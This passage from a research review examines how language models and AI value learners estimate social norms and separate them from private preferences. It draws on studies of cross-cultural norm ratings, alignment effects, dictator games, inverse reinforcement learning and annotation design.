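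On average, the models understated the differences between societies by more than half. They also often misjudged which societies were stricter. For a typical situation, the correlation across societies between a model's estimates and people's ratings was only 0.23 to 0.33. A model may correctly rate shouting as worse in a library than in a park but misjudge in which societies people mind it most. GPT-5's correlations were higher for kissing (0.62) and flirting (0.58) than for talking (0.07). Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar.

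Asking in the local language raised the correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12. But no model reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in either English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, the models gave ratings close to those they had given for the United States. These ratings weren't especially close to what Americans had said, so a learner that doesn't specify a society may get the model's inaccurate estimate of American views.

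The human samples weren't representative, and on average 70% of participants were students. This probably doesn't explain the poor results, because asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised its correlation with students' ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5, but it answered without the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5 used, so the comparison is weak evidence about progress between versions.

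National averages can also hide groups within a country. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares models' judgements with those of different demographic groups. Giving a model a group's demographic profile made little difference on average, because it moved the model closer to some groups and further from others, especially minority groups. A learner that asks a model to answer as a member of a minority may therefore represent that minority less accurately than if it had given the model no profile.

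A language model that reproduces the spread of answers to every question may still not be an adequate substitute for the people asked. In the earlier example of work messages, Offices C and D had identical ratings for each action and differed only in how each employee's two answers were related. According to *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), researchers have mostly checked simulated respondents against overall distributions or average results, which would miss this difference. The paper proposes generating simulated people from the correlations in real people's answers, which requires surveying those people first.

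### When people say one thing and think another

Models learn from what people write, and people often keep unpopular opinions to themselves. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes a simulation in which models played members of a group discussing a policy that 80% of them privately opposed. After a discussion in which most went along with the policy, the researchers privately asked the opponents what percentage of the others opposed it. The average guess was 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 49% for GPT-4o. Both models mistook public conformity for private support, as people do in pluralistic ignorance.

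Models can nevertheless predict how far people misjudge each other. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) used a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people thought only 43% were. Four models estimated this perceived share for each country. With detailed information about each country, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points, Llama 4 Maverick by 7.0, GPT-4o mini by 13.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 14.8. All four were less accurate for poorer and less connected countries.

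An ordinary regression did about as well as Claude, with an error of 4.8 points, but it had to be fitted to other countries' survey results. The best predictions also relied on knowing how many people in the country were actually willing to give, which a learner wouldn't know in a case like the Saudi one. It would have to infer private views from public ones, a harder task that Powdthavee and Geiger didn't test. Their survey also asked about willingness to give rather than what people ought to do, so the belief the models predicted is closer to an empirical expectation than to a normative one.

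### Had the models already seen the results?

A model that rates an equal split as most appropriate in the dictator game may only be repeating a result reported in many papers. Researchers seldom check for this. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which had compared models with people on new scenarios.

Powdthavee and Geiger tested for memorisation by giving models one country's figures under another country's name. The errors hardly changed, so the models probably weren't recalling each country's result. Reversing the figures for people's own willingness increased three models' errors, which suggests that those models were using the figures. For Claude, the most accurate model, the increase wasn't significant. These tests don't rule out that the models had learned the survey's main finding and assumed that people everywhere guess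 too low.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compares textbook versions of classic psychology experiments with invented versions with the same structure. A model that shows an effect only in the textbook version has probably recognised the experiment. The safest design is to collect the human answers after the models' answers. For *General Social Agents* (2025), researchers publicly registered AI systems' answers before 4,249 people played 1,490 newly generated games, so the models couldn't have been trained on the results. Researchers could do the same with norm ratings for invented situations. Memorisation is less of a concern for Eriksson and colleagues' main result, since a model that had memorised the survey should have done better.

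### The answer the model was trained to give

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. It first learns to continue text, which produces a base model, and then to give answers people approve of, which produces an aligned model. The second stage could make a model better at describing how people ought to behave than how they do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested this in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, using 120 pairs of base and aligned models. They measured how well the probability each model gave to an option, such as accepting an offer, matched 10,050 real decisions in multi-round games.

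The base model predicted people's choices better than the aligned model in 213 of 235 comparisons. Asking the models to predict what a human would do, or to act selfishly, didn't close the gap. But the aligned models did better by about 4 to 1 in one-shot games and 2 to 1 in choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment training biases models towards normative behaviour. This bias makes predictions better for simple decisions but worse when people are responding to earlier favours and slights.

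"Normative", however, can mean either socially approved or consistent with game-theoretic equilibrium. In the one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions were closer to equilibrium play, which selfish players can reach by doing things that most people disapprove of. The results are therefore stronger evidence that alignment training changes predictions than that it biases them towards socially approved behaviour. They also concern choices, not ratings. A bias towards approved answers might help a model estimate what a group considers appropriate but make it worse at estimating what people do or privately think. Comparing base and aligned models on all three questions would show whether it does.

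### Models that apply different norms

A learner might also ask a model for its own judgement instead of a prediction about people. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone who helped or refused to help another person. They told the model whether the other person had a good or bad reputation and asked which reputation the potential helper should now have.

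Almost all the models approved of helping people with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing to help them, but the models disagreed about people with a bad reputation. The table shows four possible rules and how often people in a simulation would help each other if everyone applied that rule and agreed on reputations.

| Rule | Helping someone with a bad reputation | Refusing to help them | Model close to this rule | Cooperation in the simulation |
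|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | Good | Bad | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | GPT-4o | 75% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | Llama 3.3 70B | 96% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | None | 24% |

Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B followed a mix of two norms, image score and shunning, while Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule. When people in the simulation judged each other's reputations for themselves, cooperation fell almost to zero under Llama 3.3 70B's norm but remained moderate under norms close to image score.

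Even models from the same developer could differ greatly, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. These models are now old, but a learner's norms could still change when its developer replaces one model with another, even though nobody's values have changed. Pires and colleagues didn't collect human judgements, so their results can't show which model was closest to what people think.

### A machine acting on someone's behalf

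An AI system may not be able to learn how it should behave even from perfect ratings of human behaviour. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested whether people apply the same norms to humans and language models. In a coordination game like Krupka and Weber's, 1,153 people in the UK rated ways of dividing £10 in the dictator game. For about half of them, the dictator was a person, while for the rest, that person had delegated the decision to a language model.

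| Given to the recipient | Change in mean rating when a model decides |
|---|---|
| £0 | -0.10 |
| £2 | -0.17 |
| £4 | -0.21 |
| £5 | -0.20 |
| £6 | -0.12 |
| £8 | -0.06 (not significant) |
| £10 | +0.07 (not significant) |

The equal split had the highest average rating in both groups, but raters judged eight of the eleven divisions significantly less appropriate when a model chose them. Nearly twice as many people thought giving away the whole £10 was the most appropriate choice for a model as thought so for a person.

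In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. Whether a person or a model did the rejecting made no significant difference to their ratings. They found it more acceptable for a person to reject an offer when a model had made it, but the difference was significant only for offers of more than half the money. People seem more willing to let a model refuse an unfair division than to let it choose the division.

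An AI system that copied human conduct would sometimes keep everything, as many dictators do. The British raters disapproved of this slightly more in a model than in a person. A system that instead followed the ratings of human behaviour would correctly choose the equal split but overestimate how much people approved of its choice.

These results give little reason for a machine to be more generous than a person would be. When a machine decides instead of a person, approval falls about as much for an equal split as for a £4 gift, so the gap between them hardly changes, and the gap between splitting equally and keeping everything shrinks by 0.10. The raters may have objected mainly to delegating the decision at all. A learner that only compared ways of dividing the money would miss this objection, because lowering every rating by the same amount doesn't change which option is best. To detect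 it, researchers would also have to ask people to rate an option in which the machine hands the decision back to the person.

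## Which designs an AI value learner could adapt

An AI system that learns people's values from choices they make in front of others can badly overestimate how much they want what they choose. Estimates from Bašić and Verrina's dictator game illustrate the scale. In a version of their model that gives money the same weight in private and in public, the weights are 0.763 per euro for money and 1.424 for the personal norm, while the weight on the social norm rises from 0.804 in private to 2.063 in public. This example keeps the personal norm's weight constant because it did not change significantly in public.

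Suppose dictators can either keep all €10 or split it equally. The ratings are invented.

| | Keep everything | Split equally | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | €10 | €5 | €5 |
| Social rating | -0.8 | 0.9 | -1.7 |
| Personal rating | -0.2 | 0.9 | -1.1 |

In private, the advantage of keeping everything is 0.763 × 5 − 1.424 × 1.1 − 0.804 × 1.7 = 0.88, so about 71% of dictators keep everything. In public, the weight on the social norm rises from 0.804 to 2.063, which lowers the advantage to −1.26, so only about 22% keep everything.

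A learner could be given only the public choices and how much a euro matters to people, and explain everything else with a single reward for splitting equally. To account for the 22%, that reward would have to be worth €6.65 on top of the money. In private, an equal split is worth only €3.84 to these dictators, €2.05 from the personal norm and €1.79 from the social norm. If they asked the learner to divide €10 for them in private, it would split the money equally, although most of them would have kept it.

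*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) describes a learner that infers people's concern for others' payoffs from two-option dictator games and deliberately sets aside social norms and reputation. The paper defends this as a natural starting point because other social motives build on preferences over outcomes. But in the example above, nearly half of what the split is worth in private comes from the social norm, so removing the audience doesn't remove the norm's influence.

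The table lists five designs that could help a value learner avoid this mistake.

| Design | Are existing records enough? | Has anyone built it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people for their own view and a guess about others | No, the system has to ask | Yes, as a dataset about offensive posts |
| A separate norm term in the reward | Yes, if they include ratings or show how people react to violations | Yes, mostly in simulations |
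| Using changes in visibility or custom that happen anyway | Yes, if they show who could see the choice and what the local custom was | No, though some of the theory exists |
| Generated vignettes in an interview | No, the system has to ask | Only some of the parts |
| Deliberately changing expectations | No, the system has to intervene | Only as experiments run by researchers |

### Asking annotators two questions

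In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers pay annotators to rate or compare a language model's answers. They then train a reward model to predict these judgements and use it to train the language model. An annotator who marks an answer as offensive may be offended, or may just expect other people to be. Developers could distinguish the two by asking annotators separately whether the answer offends them and whether they expect it to offend others.

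*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) used 2,310 social media posts and asked annotators whether a post offended them and whether they thought it would offend others. Their answers showed how well political groups understood each other's sense of offence. A developer could train one reward model on each set of answers and look for cases where the two models' scores differ.

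*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a larger recent study, came close to this design. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 value-laden prompts. They also rated criteria for a good answer from -10 (something to avoid) to 10 (something to do). The released data contain one ranking by personal preference and another by what would be best for the world. Neither ranking records participants' guesses about what others think, but one more question could have collected them. Such data can affect real systems, since OpenAI used input from over 1,000 people to revise its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

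Asking annotators for their own views and asking them to guess other people's require different kinds of annotator. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that annotators can provide evidence of a community's beliefs either by being good at detecting them or by forming a representative sample of the community. Guesses depend on skill at detecting beliefs, so a few well-informed residents may be enough, but answers about people's own views require a representative sample. The instructions must also tell annotators not to judge as the developer would, because those judgments would reveal neither their own views nor their neighbours'.

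Careless answers are a more serious problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that annotators often answer without having a real opinion. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority judgement about harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

With paired questions, carelessness can look like pluralistic ignorance. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators would object to an answer if they thought about it, and all 100 correctly guess this. If 30 annotators, with the same mix of views as the rest, choose at random when giving their own view, only about 71 will object. The data will then show a nine-point gap between private and perceived opinion, even though nobody misjudged what the others think. Asking some questions twice would help detect the random answers.

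### Giving norms their own term

A learner could also add norms to its model of people's rewards, as Bašić and Verrina did with their ratings. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that infer norms without any ratings. Each agent has its own desires but assumes that everyone follows a common set of norms. The reward it acts on is roughly

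*R*′ = *R* − the sum of *pC* over all the norms that the action would break,

where *R* is the reward from its own desires, *p* is the probability that a norm exists, and *C* is the cost of breaking it. If an apple is worth 1 and breaking a norm costs 2, an agent that is 90% sure of a norm against taking the apple gets 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and leaves it. An agent that is only 30% sure gets 0.4 and takes it.

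The agents lived in a world of apple orchards and a river that needed cleaning. A newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms and had to pick these out of 68 possible ones. After 300 steps it had found 83% of the five on average, but only 32% of the norms it inferred were real, so roughly nine of about 13 were false. For example, the experienced agents cleaned the river so regularly that nobody moved around while it was very dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving then was forbidden.

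A value learner that infers too many norms would treat things people want as rules they put up with, which is the opposite of the mistake in the dictator game. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method also can't tell Anna from Ben, because a town of people like Anna, who split money out of conviction, would provide the same evidence of a norm as a town of people like Ben. To simplify the task, the method's agents assume that everyone else knows the norms, so they can't represent a group whose members are wrong about each other.

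Language models may make a similar mistake. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, Kimi-K2.7 underestimated private opposition to the policy even more than GPT-4o did, guessing 42% on average when the true figure was 80%.

Other researchers look for limits that people with different goals all respect. If a courier, a jogger and a tourist all walk around a lawn, there may be a rule against crossing it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method by Lindner and colleagues that works without information about anyone's goals. It permits only mixtures of what people have already done, so it may forbid something harmless that nobody did. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) lets the shared limit carry a different weight in each task, and explains that applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to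 everyone's combined data would not be enough. Neither method shows whether people avoid the lawn because of a rule or because they all dislike wet grass.

Designers can also write the norms themselves. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), an agent in a game between pedestrians and vehicles earned extra reward for following three principles, including being predictable. It did much better than an agent trained only on the task. Rewarding such principles makes a machine easier to deal with but doesn't teach it anyone's norms.

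### Can current models work out an unfamiliar norm?

Two recent studies tested this with arbitrary rules that models could not have learned in training. In one, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer runs errands in a simulated café or shop among five to nine other agents who follow a hidden norm, such as a particular way of queueing. Anyone who breaks the norm is immediately marked with a red X. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new errands without breaking it.

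The best model, Claude Opus 5, managed this 55.3% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose to 90.7% when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than following it. The models learned most from their own violations, less from those of others, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that it had to keep its distance from members of another group, and it kept to this rule while other agents broke it 173 times without penalty. Learning poorly from others' behavior is a serious weakness for a value learner that works from records, because it has no violations of its own to learn from.

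*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer in a group of models that discussed exam questions. The group ignored anyone who broke a hidden rule, such as one that required a made-up word in place of "because". A newcomer that could only remember past discussions failed to learn the rules, even when it was a leading model. Adding a separate component to infer the norm and edit the newcomer's messages helped considerably, but the results varied with the rule and the model. This component also copied the group's meaningless habits along with the real rule, even when copying them carried a penalty.

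Li and colleagues found less of this copying. When they gave the other agents an irrelevant habit, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the norm, although the habit lowered its success on two of eight norms. But the model had already mastered these norms, and the red X marked exactly which action had broken the rule. In ordinary life, disapproval is often as uninformative as the silence in Wynn and colleagues' experiment, so their result is probably the better guide for a value learner.

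### Using changes that happen anyway

Existing records may let a learner separate people's motives if they include both public and private choices, or choices by people who moved between places with different customs. In the dictator example, three situations would be enough.

| Situation | Keep everything | Value of splitting, beyond the money |
|---|---|---|
| Public, society favours splitting | 22% | €6.65 |
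| Private, society favours splitting | 71% | €3.84 |
| Private, society rates both options equally | 90% | €2.05 |

The difference between the first two rows, €2.81, is the effect of the audience. The difference between the last two rows, €1.79, is the effect of the social norm when nobody is watching. The remainder is the personal norm. A record that varied only in visibility would not separate the personal norm from the effect of the social norm when nobody is watching.

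In real records, people often choose their audience and their neighbours. Those who hide their donations may differ from those who don't, and a town may have a custom of sharing because generous people live there. A learner would do better to follow the same people through a change they didn't choose, such as a charity's decision to stop publishing donors' names, though other things may change at the same time. *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities* (2026) proposes a model in which people value a norm for its own sake and also gain more from following it when others do. Norms in this model can reinforce each other, so a reform that weakens one can weaken another too. A learner that tracked only the second norm would attribute its weakening to the wrong cause.

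The records must also show how the people involved are related. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants read stories in which a character shared food, for example by cutting a burrito in two or taking bites directly from another person's. Only a model that took the relationship into account reproduced what participants inferred about the character's wishes. A purchase record could not distinguish these stories because it would show one burrito in every version.

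### What several environments can reveal

Research on inverse reinforcement learning has studied when choices in several environments reveal a reward function that choices in one environment can't. For example, an employee may reply to messages on Sundays because he enjoys it or because he dreads a full inbox on Monday. As Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, an analyst can shift rewards between periods without changing which actions are best. If *r* is a reward function that explains the behaviour, so is

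*r*(*s*, *a*) + *d* × (average *h* of the next situation) − *h*(*s*),

where *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, *d* is how much the person values the next period relative to this one, and *h* can assign any number to each situation. These reward functions can give different predictions once actions have different consequences. If the company starts clearing every inbox on Sunday night, the employee who dreads Mondays will stop replying and the one who enjoys it will continue.

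Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments. They proved that a learner free to design any environment can remove all the ambiguity about rewards that affects choices with a small number of experiments. The learner still can't tell whether the same amount has been added to every reward, or whether rewards are measured in cents or dollars, but neither changes a choice. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents ways to choose a sequence of environments for a demonstrator. In an example from *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) with two simple grid worlds, teaching in one produced a reward that worked in both, but teaching in the other did not.

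*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition for recovering the reward from choices observed in two given environments. With *n* possible situations, there are 2*n* unknowns, one long-run value for each situation in each environment. The observed choices must provide 2*n* − 1 independent equations, which leaves only the harmless constant undetermined.

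These results assume that people have the same reward function in every environment. Ben appears to violate this, because he values an equal split at $6 in one place and at nothing in another. The learner can restore the assumption by treating others' expectations as part of the situation, so that Ben's utility is always *m* + 6*sE*, where *E* is 1 if others expect a split. But Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of environments can identify the full reward if the situation includes something, such as the weather, that develops independently of everything else, including the person's actions. For one person in a large group, other people's expectations are nearly this independent.

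The reason is easy to see in Ben's case. Suppose his utility is

*m* + 6*sE* + *cE*,

where *c* is how he feels about being subject to the expectation at all. Because *cE* is the same whether he splits or keeps the money, it never affects that choice. If *c* is 0, he enjoys meeting expectations. If it is −6, he feels bad when he fails to meet them and gains nothing when he succeeds. A learner can find out which by letting him avoid the expectation, as in the dictator games with a quiet exit, or by asking him.

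Rolland and colleagues also show that rewards are easier to identify if they can depend on only a few features. But if the designer leaves out a relevant feature, the learner can reach a unique answer that is wrong. The learner in the first example failed because its designer had allowed only one feature besides money.

### Vignettes written for one person

A value learner usually can't change someone's surroundings, but it could ask how they would act in different ones. A language model could interview Ben about his own office and ask whether he would still reply on Sundays if his colleagues had stopped replying and most of them thought nobody should.

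The system could choose the question whose answer it expects to be most informative. Suppose it thinks Ben is equally likely to be following a norm or his own conviction. People of both types would reply 90% of the time if colleagues expected it, so asking about that situation wouldn't help distinguish them. If asked what they would do if colleagues had stopped, 80% of norm-followers would say they would stop, compared with 10% of those with a conviction. If Ben says he would stop, the probability that he is a norm-follower rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If people are bad at imagining the situation, and the shares are 60% and 30% instead, it rises only to 67%.

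This kind of interviewer is still a proposal, but some of its parts exist. Hitzig and colleagues used a language model to write contrasting answers for people to rank, and the published prompts were also synthetic. The interviewer would still have to vary the two expectations separately and check that the user understood them.

An interview by an AI system has weaknesses beyond the usual ones of hypothetical questions. The user may give answers meant to please the system or the company that runs it. A model that misjudges local customs may write stories that the user finds absurd, and a long series of questions about the same office will reveal what the system is testing. The user might also mistake an invented statement about colleagues for fact. The system therefore has to label its stories as imaginary, and it should compare the answers with what the user later does.

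### Changing expectations on purpose

The strongest test would be an information treatment in which the system itself tells randomly chosen users what their colleagues really do or think. Unlike existing records, this test separates the effect of expectations from other differences between people. It also uses real choices, which vignettes do not.

It is also the hardest design to justify in a deployed system, because it changes the beliefs it is supposed to measure and may change people's own values too. *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026) presents a model in which people have limited information about what is appropriate and learn more from statistics about others' attitudes or behaviour. The same statistic can therefore change both what someone believes others approve of and what they themselves think is right. After such a test, the system can't simply return to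 the person's earlier preference.

Economists who run these experiments usually recruit a few hundred volunteers and can correct misunderstandings afterwards, but an assistant used by everyone in an office could change the norm itself. If it tells half the employees that few colleagues reply on Sundays, they may stop replying, and the other half will notice. This would affect people who never agreed to take part, and it would spoil the experiment by changing the comparison group's expectations.

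A more defensible version would give information only to people who ask for it. Suppose employees at many offices want to know whether their colleagues expect replies on Sundays. The system could survey each office and randomly choose whether everyone there who asked gets the full results in the first week or the second. Randomizing offices rather than individuals would make employees who have the results less likely to influence those still waiting. This too is only a proposal, and it would reveal the preferences only of people curious enough to ask.

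### Should a value learner discard norms?

Once a learner has separated Ben's private preference from the norm, someone has to decide what the system should do with each. One option is to serve the private preference. A system that learns from people's behaviour instead will help to preserve a norm even when most of them privately reject it. If it also acts on their behalf, it will add to the visible compliance that misled them.

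On the opposing view, people may have no separate private preferences for an AI to serve. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences from memories, identity and social context. It criticises inverse reinforcement learning and similar approaches for assuming that preferences are fixed. An earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), argues that much discussion of alignment ignores people's deep disagreements about values. It contrasts adding up people's preferences with a jury's task of deciding what it may lawfully conclude, whatever its members believe.

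Norms can also give people something they want but can't get alone. Everyone in a queue might prefer to go first, yet most would be sorry to see queues disappear. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation, agents collected more apples in total when they followed the norms, and fewer orchards dried up. Many people also follow customs out of respect for those they live with, and a system that attributed this only to pressure would be wrong about their motives.

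But these arguments don't justify keeping every norm. Many of the norms that arose on their own in the same simulation served no purpose, and agents kept following them because breaking any norm carried a penalty. Even if all preferences come from society, a person can still wish a particular norm would go away.

Part of the dispute comes from confusing a policy of ignoring a norm on someone's behalf with a policy of helping to end it. The table shows how each would affect Ben, in dollars.

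| | Split, others expect it | Keep, others expect a split | Keep, nobody expects a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben enjoys meeting expectations | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben feels bad about disappointing people | 5 | 4 | 10 |

If an assistant keeps the money for Ben while others still expect him to split it, Ben is $1 worse off in either case. If the expectation disappears, he loses $1 in the first case but gains $5 in the second. The assistant should therefore normally respect the norm while it lasts, unless following it harms someone else. Whether it should help end the norm depends on how Ben feels about the norm, which his ordinary choices don't reveal, and on how ending it would affect the stranger who now gets $5.

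### Storing the condition with the preference

A learner can store Ben's conditional preference without settling this dispute. It can record that splitting is worth $6 to him if others expect it and nothing otherwise, and leave the choice of policy for later.

| What the learner stored | To respect the current norm | To serve Ben's private preference | To respect norms after this one ends |
|---|---|---|---|
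| "Splitting is worth $6" | Split | Split (wrong) | Split (wrong) |
| "Ben prefers to keep the money" | Keep (wrong) | Keep | Keep |
| "Splitting is worth $6 if others expect it" | Split | Keep | Keep |

Only the last record leads to the right answer in every column. It also lets the system adapt to a change in the norm without observing Ben again.

Common ways of collecting data tend to lose such conditions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people often attach conditions to what they want from AI, such as "if requested" or "not by default", and that comparisons between two answers don't preserve them. Summaries can lose them too. One criterion in *CoVal* was that an answer about polygyny in rural Senegal should avoid moral or religious commentary "unless asked". The shortened list, which keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, omits this one.

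A useful record would include Ben's own view, what he expects others to do and approve of, whose expectations matter to him, and how he feels about being subject to them. The system should mark anything it doesn't know as unknown instead of inferring it from his behaviour, and record when it learned everything else, because expectations change. Such records would also be sensitive, since an employer who read them would learn which employees work on Sundays only because they think their colleagues expect it, and how to keep them doing so.
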